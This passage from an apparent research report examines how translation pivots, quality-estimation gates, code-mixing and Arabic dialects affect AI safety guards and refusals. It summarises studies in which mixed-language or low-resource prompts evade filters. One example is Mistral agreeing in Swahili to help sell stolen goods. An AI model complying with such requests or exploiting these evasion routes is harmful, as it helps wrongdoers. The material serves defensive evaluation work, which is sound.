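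The answers also suggest that the models often failed to understand the questions. Qwen2.5 answered a Twi question in French and identified the language as Wolof. Mistral answered an Amharic question with strings that aren't Amharic words. The main text presents a coherent Swahili answer, in which Mistral agrees to help sell stolen goods, as proof that the model understood but didn't refuse. Yet the note beside the example describes Mistral's understanding of that question as limited and says that it failed to understand the literal version. These results fit a failure to understand at least as well as a failure to refuse despite understanding.

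### Could English trigger the missing refusals?

If a model understands a harmful request but doesn't refuse, translating the request into English might be enough to trigger a refusal. Even a clumsy translation could work if it kept the harmful meaning. If the model doesn't understand the request, translation may instead remove an accidental protection by giving the model a version it can answer.

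A pivot for answering reduces harmful answers when

q × c_English < m × c_original

where, as before, q is the chance that the harm survives translation and m the chance that the model understands the original. The chance of complying, c, now has a separate value for each language. The table compares three cases, assuming poor translation with a q of 0.6. The first two use the refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues and count every request that the model understood and didn't refuse as a harmful answer. The third uses Grok's unsafe-answer rates.

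| Case | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests, original text | Same, through English |
|---|---|---|
| The model always understands the original (m = 1) | 561 | 73 |
| The model understands 10% of the originals (m = 0.1) | 56 | 73 |
| Grok in Bengali | 123 | 132 |

In the first case, the pivot prevents most harmful answers even though 40% of the requests lose their harmful meaning. In the second, the pivot slightly increases the number of harmful answers, although it would also make the system much more useful for harmless questions. In the third, better translation increases the number of harmful answers through English, which approaches 220 as q approaches 1. The first comparison probably overstates the pivot's benefit, since the refusal rate of 87.9% is an average for prepared prompts in ten languages, and models may refuse rough machine-translated English less often.

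A pivot for checking can't trigger the answering model's refusal in this way, so the guard model matters more in languages where the answering model rarely refuses. At the rates Aziz and colleagues found, the answering model would fail to refuse 56% of the harmful requests that get past the guard in a low-resource language, compared with 12% in a high-resource one. Refusal rates don't measure how dangerous the resulting answers are, so a developer would also need speakers of the language to check whether those answers are usable or just confused.

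## Can a quality score show when a translation should not be trusted?

A quality score can show this only roughly. A program can score a translation without a correct version to compare it with, and low scores tend to go with bad translations. But even the best of these programs fail to flag many bad translations. They also score the sentence as a whole, while a safety verdict may depend on a single word.

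Researchers call this kind of scoring quality estimation (QE). A developer could use a QE model as a gate in front of an English guard model:

1. The system translates the message into English.
2. The QE model compares the original with the translation and gives the pair a score.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the guard model judges the English.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the system uses a fallback, such as a guard that reads the original text or a human reviewer.

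X-Guard has no such gate, though one might have stopped some of its overlong translations. Developers can roughly estimate how well a gate would work from related tasks, such as choosing which translations an expert should check.

### How a QE model works

BLASER 3, which Alastruey and colleagues built alongside their translation models, accepts source text in more than 1,600 languages. It relies on a separate model, OmniSONAR, that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar embeddings whatever their language, so a good translation should have an embedding close to that of its source.

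BLASER 3 joins the source embedding s and the translation embedding t into one long list, together with their difference and their product:

[ s ; t ; |s − t| ; s × t ]

It calculates the last two parts number by number. Suppose the source embedding begins 0.6, −0.2 and the translation embedding begins 0.5, 0.3. The differences are then 0.1 and 0.5, and the products are 0.30 and −0.06. The large difference and negative product in the second position suggest that the sentences disagree about something. A small neural network condenses the resulting 4,096 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. During training, it learns to make the squared gap between its score and the human rating as small as possible:

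error = (predicted score − human rating)²

The training data include about 1.6 million rated translations in 204 directions (Nepali to English and English to Nepali count as two). Human ratings exist for few languages, so the team also made artificial ones. Five translation systems translated two million sentences that already had a human reference translation, and MetricX-24 scored the results using those references. BLASER 3 then learned to predict the scores without the references.

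OmniSONAR stays fixed during training. Earlier quality estimation models were trained by updating a whole multilingual model on a few translation directions, and Alastruey and colleagues say this limits how well they work in languages they weren't trained on.

### How far the scores agree with people

The usual test of a QE model is the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings, where 1 means a perfect match. Alastruey and colleagues measured this on Met-BOUQuET, a collection of human ratings that now covers 161 translation directions. The table shows the average correlations for the part that was ready when they tested BLASER 3.

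| QE model | Into English (17 directions) | Out of English (19 directions) |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER 3 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.51 | 0.45 |

BLASER 3 is clearly ahead for translation into English, which a guard model needs, but has no advantage for translation out of English, which a pivot for answering uses for replies. The team's explanation is that the source side of a QE task contains proper sentences, which OmniSONAR represents well, while the translation side contains errors. If so, the advantage may shrink for messages with slang and misspellings, which aren't proper sentences either. BLASER 3 had also trained on other Met-BOUQuET ratings in the same 77 directions, which its rivals presumably had not, so 0.65 is probably optimistic for a new language.

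Scarce data makes the scores less reliable. A later comparison used a larger part of Met-BOUQuET and included COMETKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET. COMETKiwi's correlation was 0.54 for translation between high-resource languages and 0.35 for translation from lower-resource into high-resource languages. The best reference-free result fell from 0.62 to 0.52. "Lower-resource" here means any language with fewer than 50 million sentence pairs, so the group includes many languages with far more data than Bashkir.

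Training on human ratings for the language itself seems to help a lot. In *When LLMs Struggle*, Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025) tested QE models on translations from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala into English. A later version of COMETKiwi, fine-tuned on human ratings for eight language pairs including these three, reached 0.86 for Estonian, 0.79 for Nepali and 0.70 for Sinhala. Language models given only instructions and a few examples reached at most 0.64, 0.49 and 0.48. But those models had at most 13 billion parameters and are now old, so current ones may well do better.

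The test sets differ, so the increase from 0.35 to 0.70 or more doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also requires Sinhala speakers to rate translations. A developer who can find them could ask them to label harmful messages instead, and use the labels to train a guard that works directly in Sinhala.

Zhang and colleagues report some evidence that scores aren't always less reliable for languages with less data. They compared four automatic measures with native speakers' ratings of the MultiJail prompts. The average correlation was 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and only 0.09 for Chinese, the best-resourced of the three. For COMETKiwi alone, the figures were 0.29, 0.27 and 0.10.

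All of these correlations are low, partly because few of the translations were bad. Only one person rated each language, so the differences between languages may reflect how the three raters used the scale. The translations were also out of English. The result suggests that quality estimation (QE) doesn't necessarily fail in Bengali, but a correlation of 0.29 is too weak for a developer to rely on when deciding which translations to reject.

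A good correlation doesn't show where to put the threshold. Each Met-BOUQuET correlation covers only one translation direction, so a QE model could score every Yoruba translation 0.2 too low without changing its correlation for Yoruba. A gate with the same threshold for all languages would then reject many good Yoruba translations. Choosing a threshold for Yoruba requires human ratings of Yoruba translations, even if the QE model itself needed none.

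### Ten thousand messages through a gate

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages in one language and translates 2,000 of them badly. Its gate rejects 60% of the bad translations and 20% of the good ones.

| | Bad translations | Good translations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (sent to the fallback) | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| Accepted (judged in English) | 800 | 6,400 | 7,200 |

The share of bad translations among those the guard judges falls from 20% to 11%. But 2,800 messages go to the fallback, and more than half of these had good translations.

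The 60% and 20% are invented but consistent with the published correlations. The next table assumes that QE scores and human ratings follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, that the worst 20% of translations count as bad, and that the gate always rejects the 28% with the lowest scores.

| Rank correlation with human ratings | Bad translations rejected | Good translations rejected | Bad share of accepted translations |
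|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (BLASER 3 into English) | 67% | 18% | 9% |
| 0.52 (MetricX-24 into English) | 57% | 21% | 12% |
| 0.35 (COMETKiwi from lower-resource languages) | 47% | 23% | 15% |
| 0 (random rejection) | 28% | 28% | 20% |

Even the best of these gates lets through a third of the bad translations. With COMETKiwi's correlation, it lets through more than half.

The result also depends on how often the translator is wrong. If it gets 6,000 of the 10,000 messages wrong and the gate works as well as before, the gate rejects 3,600 bad translations and 800 good ones. Of the 5,600 it accepts, 2,400 are bad, or 43%. The developer could raise the threshold, but the system would then send most messages to the fallback instead of the pivot. A gate of this quality is therefore most useful where translation is already fairly good.

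### When one word decides the verdict

So far, a "bad" translation has meant one that people would rate poorly, but a guard model only needs a translation that leads to the right verdict. "Tomorrow I him kill, knife have" is terrible English, yet any guard should flag it. Google Translate rendered an Arabic tweet as "I really don't want to commit suicide", which is perfect English but the opposite of what the tweet said. A gate based on general quality may reject the first translation and accept the second.

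This can make a gate look better than it is. Suppose that only 200 of the 2,000 bad translations in the example would change the guard's verdict, and that these are fluent sentences with one wrong word. If the gate rejects them at the same 20% rate as good translations, 160 of the 200 get through. The gate can still reject 60% of bad translations overall, because the other 1,800 are easier to spot.

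How often this happens is unclear. The metrics that Alastruey and colleagues checked by hand gave overly high scores to translations with a single key word wrong, such as the one with tomatoes instead of cucumbers. They were also less reliable when the meaning depended on other sentences in the paragraph. But they usually gave low scores to obvious hallucinations and to translations with the opposite meaning, so they might well give the reversed tweet a low score. The comparison covered only Swedish–English and Italian–Romanian, all well-resourced languages.

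The metrics also tended to favour literal translations. This bias is a problem for a safeguard because translating a euphemism for killing literally can hide its meaning.

Critical errors, which Saadany and colleagues looked for in the Arabic tweets, are a more suitable target. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested a similar target on Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English. Metzger counted an error as major if it materially changed the meaning, for instance by omitting essential content, reversing a negation or attributing an action to the wrong person. An estimated 2.9% of the Pali translations had a major error.

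The most successful method was to ask three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to rate each translation from 0 to 100, given only the Pali and the English. In a sample of 3,000 translations, the 10% with the lowest average ratings contained 82% of the major errors. The AUC was 0.97.

Those figures are biased in the score's favour, because the same three models were also used to identify which translations contained major errors, with the help of a published English translation. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations by hand. Against these labels, the AUC was still 0.92. The lowest-rated 10% contained 47% of the major errors, out of a possible 55%, since there were 91 major errors and only 50 translations in that group.

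The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. When models about as strong as the translators did the rating, the AUC against the human labels fell to 0.79. In a small trial, a reduced version of COMETKiwi did little better than chance.

These results suggest that a strong language model can spot critical errors that an ordinary QE model misses. But they come from Buddhist scripture, which is more formal and repetitive than phone messages, and the models may have seen published English translations of the same passages in training. Running a strong model on every message would also be expensive for a live service, and a developer who can afford it could have the model translate the message, or judge the original, instead of grading a weaker model's translation.

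A developer could keep the strong judge for the riskiest messages. Metzger measured how rare and unformulaic each Pali passage was, which can be done before translation. Checking the 20% of translations whose source passages scored highest would find an estimated 49% of the major errors. In a chat service, a similar measure could pick out messages full of slang or unusual spellings. It shows only that a message is hard to translate, though, and many hard messages will have been translated well enough.

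### Checking whether the safety label survives

Another option is to ignore translation quality and check whether the verdict changes. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) did this in *CultureGuard* when preparing training data for a guard model at NVIDIA. They started with labelled English examples, adapted some to other cultures, and translated them all into eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai, with Google Translate. They then translated each example back into English, ran an English guard on both English versions, and discarded the example if the guard's two labels differed.

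For instance, if a question about how to rob a house came back as a question about how to visit one, the label would change from unsafe to safe. If it came back as how to burgle a home, the label would stay the same and the example would stay in the data. Joshi and colleagues reasoned that a small change in meaning does little harm to a guard's training, while a wrong label does a lot. The check also doesn't require a guard that understands Hindi or Thai.

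The label check and a second filter, in which a language model rated the translations, together raised the guard's average F1 score across several benchmarks from 83.1 to 84.2. Much of the improvement came from XSafety, where the score rose from 62.8 to 67.0, while the score on PolyGuardPrompts hardly changed. The averages don't show how much the label check contributed by itself, and none of the eight languages is as short of data as Twi or Bashkir.

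The check works because it starts with an English text whose label is known. A live gate starts with a message in another language, so its first English version is already a translation. If the system translated that version back into the original language and into English again, then compared the two English labels, it could still miss an error in the first translation. For example, when the Gulf Arabic plea became "my father committed suicide", a perfect translation of that mistake into Arabic and back would still be about a father's suicide. The two labels would agree, and the gate would accept the translation.

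To catch this, the system would have to compare the user's Arabic with the back-translated Arabic. Metzger tried the equivalent with Pali by measuring how many short strings of letters the original and the back-translation shared. This measure separated major errors from other translations with an AUC of 0.82, but it added little to signals that are easier to compute, such as the rarity of the passage and how much the three models' translations differed.

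Back-translation is also likely to reject good translations, because models write low-resource languages worse than they read them. A message may be translated correctly into English and then badly back into the original language. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their filter discards good examples for this reason. Each such error removed one of their hundreds of thousands of training examples, but in a live service it would reject a good translation of a user's message.

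A multilingual toxicity classifier, such as OmniTOX by Alastruey and colleagues, would avoid the need for back-translation. The system could score the original and the translation and look for a large drop in the toxicity score. But if the classifier can recognise the harm in the original, the system can flag the message without translating it.

### Where the rejected messages go

A gate can make a safeguard worse if the fallback is weak. Return to the example with 2,000 bad translations in 10,000, and suppose that all 10,000 messages are harmful and that a bad translation always removes the harm. As before, the guard flags 95% of messages whose harm survives and 5% of the others. Without a gate, its recall is

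0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

With the gate, the guard's recall on the 7,200 accepted messages is 0.85. If g is the fallback's recall on the other 2,800, the recall of the whole system is

0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28g = 0.612 + 0.28g

The gate therefore improves recall only if the fallback catches more than 56% of the harmful messages it receives. Overall recall rises to 0.84 if the fallback catches 80% of them, and falls to 0.72 if it catches 40%.

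The main fallbacks differ in speed, cost and who has to put up with them. These comparisons are rough because the details depend on the service.

| Fallback | Delay | Cost to the developer | Who is inconvenienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that reads the original | Slight | Low, if a suitable guard exists | Users whose messages it misjudges |
| Second translator | Slight to moderate | A second translation and another quality check | Users whose messages both translators get wrong |
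| Clarifying question | Until the user replies | Low | Everyone who has to rephrase |
| Human review | Minutes to days | High | Users who wait, and reviewers who read harmful messages |
| Refusal | None | Very low | Everyone whose translation scores badly |

A guard that checks the original text is the obvious first choice for a chat service because it is fast and requires no action from the user. OmniTOX would add especially little computation to BLASER 3, since both use OmniSONAR embeddings, which the system has to compute anyway. Its AUC averaged 0.86 across 30 languages, ranging from 0.66 to 0.97, but Alastruey and colleagues could not test it in the other 1,570 or so. It is also designed to detect toxic language rather than polite requests for dangerous help.

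Sharing embeddings is efficient, but if OmniSONAR misrepresents a message in a language it handles poorly, the quality score and the toxicity score may both be wrong. The gate could then accept a bad translation, or send the message to a fallback that relies on the same faulty embedding. A guard built on a different model would be safer, but for many languages the developer may not find one.

A second translator helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the Pali study, checking the 20% of translations that differed most from the other two models' versions would have found an estimated 41% of the major errors, about twice what random checking would find. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because two translators that learned from similar text can make the same error. When they disagree, the system still has to decide which translation to use. For safety, it could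 run the guard on both and flag the message if either English version looks harmful, though this would cause more false alarms.

Asking the user to rephrase takes little effort, and a person can translate the request in advance. Rephrasing works for typing errors and unusual turns of phrase, but less well for systematic errors, such as the one with the Gulf Arabic verb for "want". A request to rephrase is also a poor response to someone in crisis. In the example, 1,600 of the 2,800 people asked to rephrase would have written messages that the translator had handled well.

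Human review is the most reliable fallback if the reviewers speak the language, since they can read the original message instead of the translation. At one minute per message, 2,800 messages would take about 47 hours. That may be feasible for posts that can wait, but chatbot users won't wait until the next day for an answer. A developer could reduce the load by having a guard judge the rejected messages first and sending reviewers only those near its threshold.

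Refusing to answer a message prevents a harmful answer, but it also withholds help from people who need it. The refusals would fall mainly on speakers of badly translated languages. In the example where the translator got 60% of messages wrong, refusing everything the gate rejected would turn away 44% of users, including 800 whose messages the translator had got right.

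## What happens when a message mixes languages or scripts?

Most language identifiers and translators are designed for one language in its usual script, so a mixed message can cause errors at almost every step of an English pivot. But if the message is mostly English with a few local words, translating those words sometimes helps a guard model detect harm.

### How common is mixing?

Many people normally mix languages when they write on a phone. A Filipino teenager may switch between Tagalog and English within a sentence, and an Egyptian may type Arabic in Latin letters. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) states that most people are multilingual and that most multilingual people code-switch.

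The best figures come from India, ChatGPT's second-largest market. In *Introducing IndQA* (2025), OpenAI says it included Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in a benchmark of Indian languages because code-switching is so common in conversation. People write casual Hinglish mostly in Latin letters, according to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026). *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised. If a similar health service tested its safeguard only on Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi, the test would cover the script used in about one in six Hindi messages.

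People also switch languages when they talk to chatbots. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), between 28% and 67% of participants switched at least once, depending on the chatbot and the topic. The groups had only 18 or 24 people, and the same group could switch much more in one conversation than in another. Comparable figures for Tagalog-English or romanised Arabic are harder to find.

### One sentence through the pipeline

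*Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) romanises a Hindi sentence that means "Of these, 33 schools were closed last year alone." A parent might type it with an English question at the end: "Inmein 33 school pichle saal hi band hue hain, so where will the kids go?"

The first problem is that language identifiers typically return one label for the whole message, and no single label is right for a mix of English and romanised Hindi. If the label is English, a pipeline like X-Guard's skips translation and passes the Hindi words straight to the guard model. If the label is Hindi, the system uses a Hindi translator that may have learned mostly from Devanagari. The label could also be Urdu, because Urdu closely resembles Hindi and romanisation removes the difference in script that makes the two easy to tell apart.

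Benton and colleagues cite a test of Indian languages in which the best systems correctly identified the language of nearly 99% of sentences in native scripts but just over 80% of romanised ones. They raised the F1 score for romanised text from 74.7% to 88.2% by training on both synthetic text with varied spellings and romanised text from the web. Most of the test sentences came from Wikipedia, and each had one correct label, so phone messages that mix languages are probably harder to identify.

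Developers can easily miss this problem if they generate their test sentences automatically. One identifier scored 96.0% on sentences that a program had romanised but only 80.4% on sentences that people had romanised. The program spelled each word the same way every time, in both the test and the identifier's training data.

If the message reaches a translator, the next risk is that it copies words that look English. Copying "school" and "kids" is correct, but three other words only look English:

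| Word | Meaning in the message | English meaning |
|---|---|---|
| hi | Adds emphasis, like "alone" in "last year alone" | A greeting |
| band | Closed | A group of musicians |
| hue | Part of the verb "were closed" | A shade of colour |

A translator that copied all three might produce "Of these 33 schools last year hi band hue", which leaves the closure of the schools out of the guard's English input. A translator might instead treat "band" as the English word and produce a fluent sentence about 33 school bands. Either mistake could be serious in a message such as "main mar jaunga", which is Hindi for "I will die", because "main" and "mar" are also English words and neither is alarming.

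Spelling adds to the difficulty, because Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters. Benton and colleagues show how five transliteration models, which convert text from one script to another, spelled the eight Hindi words in the school sentence. They produced three spellings each of "inmein" and "band", four of "pichle" and two of each of the other five words. Combining them gives

3 × 3 × 4 × 2⁵ = 1,152

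ways to write the same sentence. A translator that knows "pichle" may not recognise "pichhale".

Unfamiliar spellings also affect how language models divide text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In tests of one tokeniser on eight Indian languages, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) found that romanised text needed 1.84 times as many tokens per word as native script. For Tamil, the ratio was 2.58. Romanised messages therefore take more computation to process, and the model has to work out their meaning from smaller fragments. The test text followed a fixed spelling scheme, so the ratios don't include the effect of people's varied spellings.

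### How well do machines translate mixed text?

Recent studies mostly measure translation from English into mixed or romanised text, whereas a guard model needs translation into English. Sharma and colleagues cite the closest evidence on how well models read such text, a finding that romanised input lowers language models' classification scores by up to 24 points compared with native script. Translation into English may suffer similarly, but classification scores don't measure how often a message loses its harmful meaning.

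When a system uses an English pivot to answer users, the quality of translation out of English affects its replies. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to translate 142 English questions and answers into romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash put native script into 16.9% of its Telugu answers, and Qwen3.5-35B left up to 16.2% of the Kannada answers in English. GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes of either kind.

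The automatic scores were misleading. BGE-M3, a model that compares the embeddings of two texts, gave a perfect 1.0 to answers Qwen had copied in English, while Qwen's answers in romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. Native speakers rated GPT-5.5 well above Claude Opus 4.8 (10.73 against 9.30 out of 12), though BGE-M3 scored them almost equally. The raters judged only 72 answers across the four models, with one rater per language, and the researchers chose many of those answers because something had gone wrong. The perfect score for copying is more convincing evidence against the metric, because identical texts always have identical embeddings.

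A quality gate based on embeddings could have the same weakness. If a translator returns a romanised message unchanged, the original and the "translation" match perfectly. A QE model trained on human ratings, such as BLASER 3, may have learned to penalise copies, but the developer should also check that the output is in English. That check needs a language identifier, which may misclassify romanised text as English.

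Large models seem fairly good at producing Hinglish from English. *Small Wins Big* (2026) describes Gemini 2.5's translations as highly accurate overall, but reports many that were too literal or left uncommon English words untranslated. American slang was particularly difficult. These results don't show that Gemini would be equally good at translating Hinglish into English, because it would have to handle whatever the user typed instead of choosing Hinglish words it knows.

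### When translating the local words helps

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared filter results for mixed-language prompts with results for English translations of the same prompts. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Participants wrote about 20,500 different prompts that caused image generators to produce pictures the participants considered harmful. They could write in any language, and many put local words into English sentences.

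The researchers used Google Translate to translate only the non-English parts of the mixed prompts. They ran the original and translated prompts through two filters, ShieldGemma (a guard model from Google) and Perspective API (which scores text for toxicity).

| Verdict | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
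| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing can get prompts past filters, since about 39% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English passed in mixed form, as did about 25% of those that Perspective flagged in English. But translation also removed flags almost as often as it added them. About 32% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in mixed form passed in English, as did 24% of those that Perspective flagged in mixed form. Overall, translation raised the share of flagged prompts only from 4.9% to 5.5% for ShieldGemma and from 20.6% to 20.9% for Perspective.

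The increase in prompts flagged by Perspective could easily be due to chance. If about a fifth of the prompts were mixed, as the study's language analysis suggests, Perspective's label changed to unsafe about 216 times and to safe about 204 times. ShieldGemma's label changed to unsafe about 87 times and to safe about 64 times, which is somewhat better evidence that translation made it flag more prompts.

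The study compares the verdicts with each other, not with human judgements of the text, so more flags don't necessarily mean better protection. Participants had learned to write prompts that looked harmless but produced harmful pictures, so "safe" may often have been the right verdict on the wording. One prompt was classed as unsafe when "masjid" became "mosque". The translation may have revealed an offensive request, or the filter may have reacted to the word "mosque". Another prompt, a harmless one about a man holding a rope, was flagged only when the word for rope was in Hausa, so translation removed a false alarm.

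Translation probably helped here because the sentences were already mostly in English, and Google Translate often had to supply only a noun or two. The message about the schools is harder because the translator also has to interpret the Hindi grammar. Translating local words helps most when the translator recognizes a word that the guard doesn't. If the guard recognizes a local slur and the translator turns it into a neutral word, translation makes the verdict worse.

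A developer could check both versions and flag the prompt if either looks unsafe. ShieldGemma would then flag 7.0% of these prompts and Perspective 25.9%, including the false alarms from both versions.

Translating the whole message may help too: on mixed-language prompts, X-Guard reportedly scored 83%, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3.

### How mixing affects the answering model

A pivot for checking relies on the answering model to refuse any harmful mixed message that the guard misses. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) tested three small models on harmful prompts in English and in synthetic mixtures of English with ten other languages. GPT-4o judged the answers. On prompts about widely recognised harms, phi-4's rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.5% in English to 69.1% in the mixtures.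 The paper's results table gives slightly lower averages for phi-4 and also covers prompts about harms specific to one culture, such as caste discrimination.

| Model | Widely recognised harms: English → mixed | Culture-specific harms: English → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 9.2% → 67.6% | 36.6% → 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% → 49.1% | 74.8% → 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% → 72.1% | 74.2% → 84.7% |

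Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how much each word influenced the models' answers. Words that signalled harm had less influence in the mixed prompts, which would explain why the models refused less often.

If these rates hold for real messages, a pivot for answering could prevent many unsafe answers to the first kind of prompt by giving the model English. It would help much less with culture-specific harms, because Llama and Mistral gave unsafe answers to about three-quarters of those prompts even in English. The results may not carry over to ordinary mixed writing. A program made the mixtures, the models are small and no longer recent, and no person confirmed GPT-4o's judgements.

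Newer commercial models seem steadier. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the refusal rate depends on which part of a request is translated. They varied two parts of each of 190 harmful requests, putting each part into English, Chinese or Spanish and leaving the rest of the sentence in English, which gave nine versions of each request. They mainly compared the versions with only one part translated.

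For Mistral Small 4, the choice of part changed the refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points in Spanish but only 2.6 in Chinese. Its lowest refusal rate was 73.7%, compared with 88.4% for the all-English version. The differences were about 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash in both languages and for DeepSeek in Spanish, but none of these remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests in every version.

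These effects are much smaller than those Banerjee and colleagues found, though one study measured refusals and the other measured unsafe answers. Chinese and Spanish are also well-resourced languages, and automatic checks had removed many badly translated requests. The two translated parts also differed in length, so Zhou and colleagues can't say whether Mistral responded to the part's role or to the amount of Spanish. A test that translates the whole prompt would not detect this variation.

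### Which remedies are worth trying?

Span-level language identification labels each stretch of text separately. For the message about the schools, it would ideally mark everything before the comma as Hindi, so that only that part goes to a Hindi translator. This should work well for long stretches or for languages in different scripts, but a single word provides little evidence of its language. Rastogi and colleagues used an identifier designed for mixed text, and the languages it reported most often still included some that were implausible for the regions, such as Greek and Russian.

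Once the language labels are right, translating parts separately may do little damage. When Zhou and colleagues translated English into Chinese and Spanish and back, isolated phrases stayed at least as similar to the original as whole sentences did. But these were complete phrases in clean English. A system that translates "band" by itself has no context to show that it means "closed".

Script normalisation converts romanised words into their standard script before translation. Ideally, all 1,152 spellings of the school sentence would become the same Devanagari sentence, which an ordinary Hindi translator could process. The system must first identify which words are Hindi, so mistakes in language identification lead to mistakes in the converted text. It may also convert "kids" into Devanagari, which a translator trained on English loanwords might still translate correctly.

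Latin letters are sometimes the better choice. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on mixed text, reports that romanisation can help models whose tokenisers break other scripts into meaningless pieces. The tokeniser that needed 1.84 times as many tokens for romanised text has the opposite problem. Developers should therefore test which script their own translator and guard handle better.

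A general language model can translate the whole message without being told its language. It can use "school" and "saal" (year) to work out that "band" means closed, so it is probably the best of these options for heavily mixed text. But when Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to state what each prompt requested, it identified both parts correctly in only 70.4% of cases. Many of those prompts were awkward because a program had assembled them, so natural messages may be easier. A language model may also refuse to translate harmful text, as Llama sometimes did in the toxicity comparison by Bell and colleagues.

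Many of these failures occur because models have seen too little mixed text, so training on more of it addresses the cause. Developers often discard web text when a language identifier is unsure of its language. Benton and colleagues point out that this removes much romanised writing from the collections that later identifiers learn from. The two web collections they examined had no romanised sentences for Bodo, Kashmiri, Maithili or Sanskrit, and only 30 for Sindhi.

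Synthetic text can fill part of the gap. In their tests, training on varied synthetic spellings improved language identification more than adding real examples from the web, and a small, fast classifier beat the previous best system. Sentences are harder to imitate than spellings. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, human annotators found that generated code-switched text was often bookish in Bengali and followed English word order too closely in Marathi. In Hindi, it often included Devanagari where people would use Latin letters.

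Gupta and colleagues recommend filtering synthetic mixtures before training, citing a study in which a smaller, filtered set worked better than the full one. They also describe a method in which a language model rewrites real mixed messages in a single language. This method is more useful for training a translator into English, because the input keeps the slang and spellings that people use. The rewritten English can still contain errors, so bilingual speakers would need to check at least a sample, especially of harmful messages. If they also labelled the originals as safe or unsafe, a guard model could learn from the mixed text directly.

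## What happens with dialects of well-supported languages?

Dialects of a well-supported language seem to weaken safeguards less than low-resource languages do, though the effect varies by dialect and model. Most of the evidence concerns Arabic. Language models translate Arabic dialects into English fairly well, and most of the answering models tested became only somewhat less safe when requests were in dialect. However, researchers have mostly run guard models on the original text, so the protection an English pivot gives dialect speakers has to be inferred from separate results on translation and safety.

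### Why "Arabic is supported" can be misleading

Arabic speakers use one variety of their language for formal purposes and another for everyday talk, a situation called diglossia. Newspapers and contracts use Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), while people chat, argue and ask for help in Egyptian, Moroccan, Gulf or another dialect. A developer who tests a translator only on MSA can truthfully list Arabic as supported, even if the translator struggles with what most users type. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) notes that systems that work well for MSA often fail on dialects.

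For example, Google Translate rendered a Gulf Arabic verb as "father". In the Gulf, "abi" means "I want", but people can spell it exactly like the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) word for "my father". A translator trained on MSA could therefore mistranslate "I want coffee" as a phrase about a father and coffee.

Dialects also have no official spelling, so two Egyptians may write the same word differently even when both use Arabic script. The meaning of a word can also change from one region to another. A Syrian who says "yaatik al-afiya" is thanking someone by wishing them good health, but in Morocco "afiya" means fire, so the same phrase can sound like a curse. If a translation system identifies a message only as Arabic, and not by dialect, it has no reliable way to choose between the two meanings.

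### How well do machines translate Arabic dialects?

*Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested more than a dozen language models on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and 15 dialects. Most of the models translated dialect into English well. Scores were higher and varied less between models when translating into English than out of it. Jais-2-70B, a model built for Arabic, did best on every test set. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), most models answered questions about a conversation more accurately when it was in MSA than in dialect, but the gap was not drastic.

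These results are more encouraging than the mistranslated tweets that Saadany and colleagues collected, perhaps partly because the models are newer. But Jon and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the test sentences during training, and a distressed tweet is probably harder to translate than a sentence in a research collection.

How well a model translates replies out of English depends a lot on whether the developer tells it which dialect to write. The table gives chrF scores for GPT-4.1-mini, one of the two strongest models in this direction.

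| Target variety | Told to write "Arabic" | Told which variety to write |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| Egyptian | 32.5 | 52.2 |
| Syrian | 34.3 | 51.1 |
| Saudi | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| Lebanese | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Moroccan | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Tunisian | 25.3 | 36.1 |

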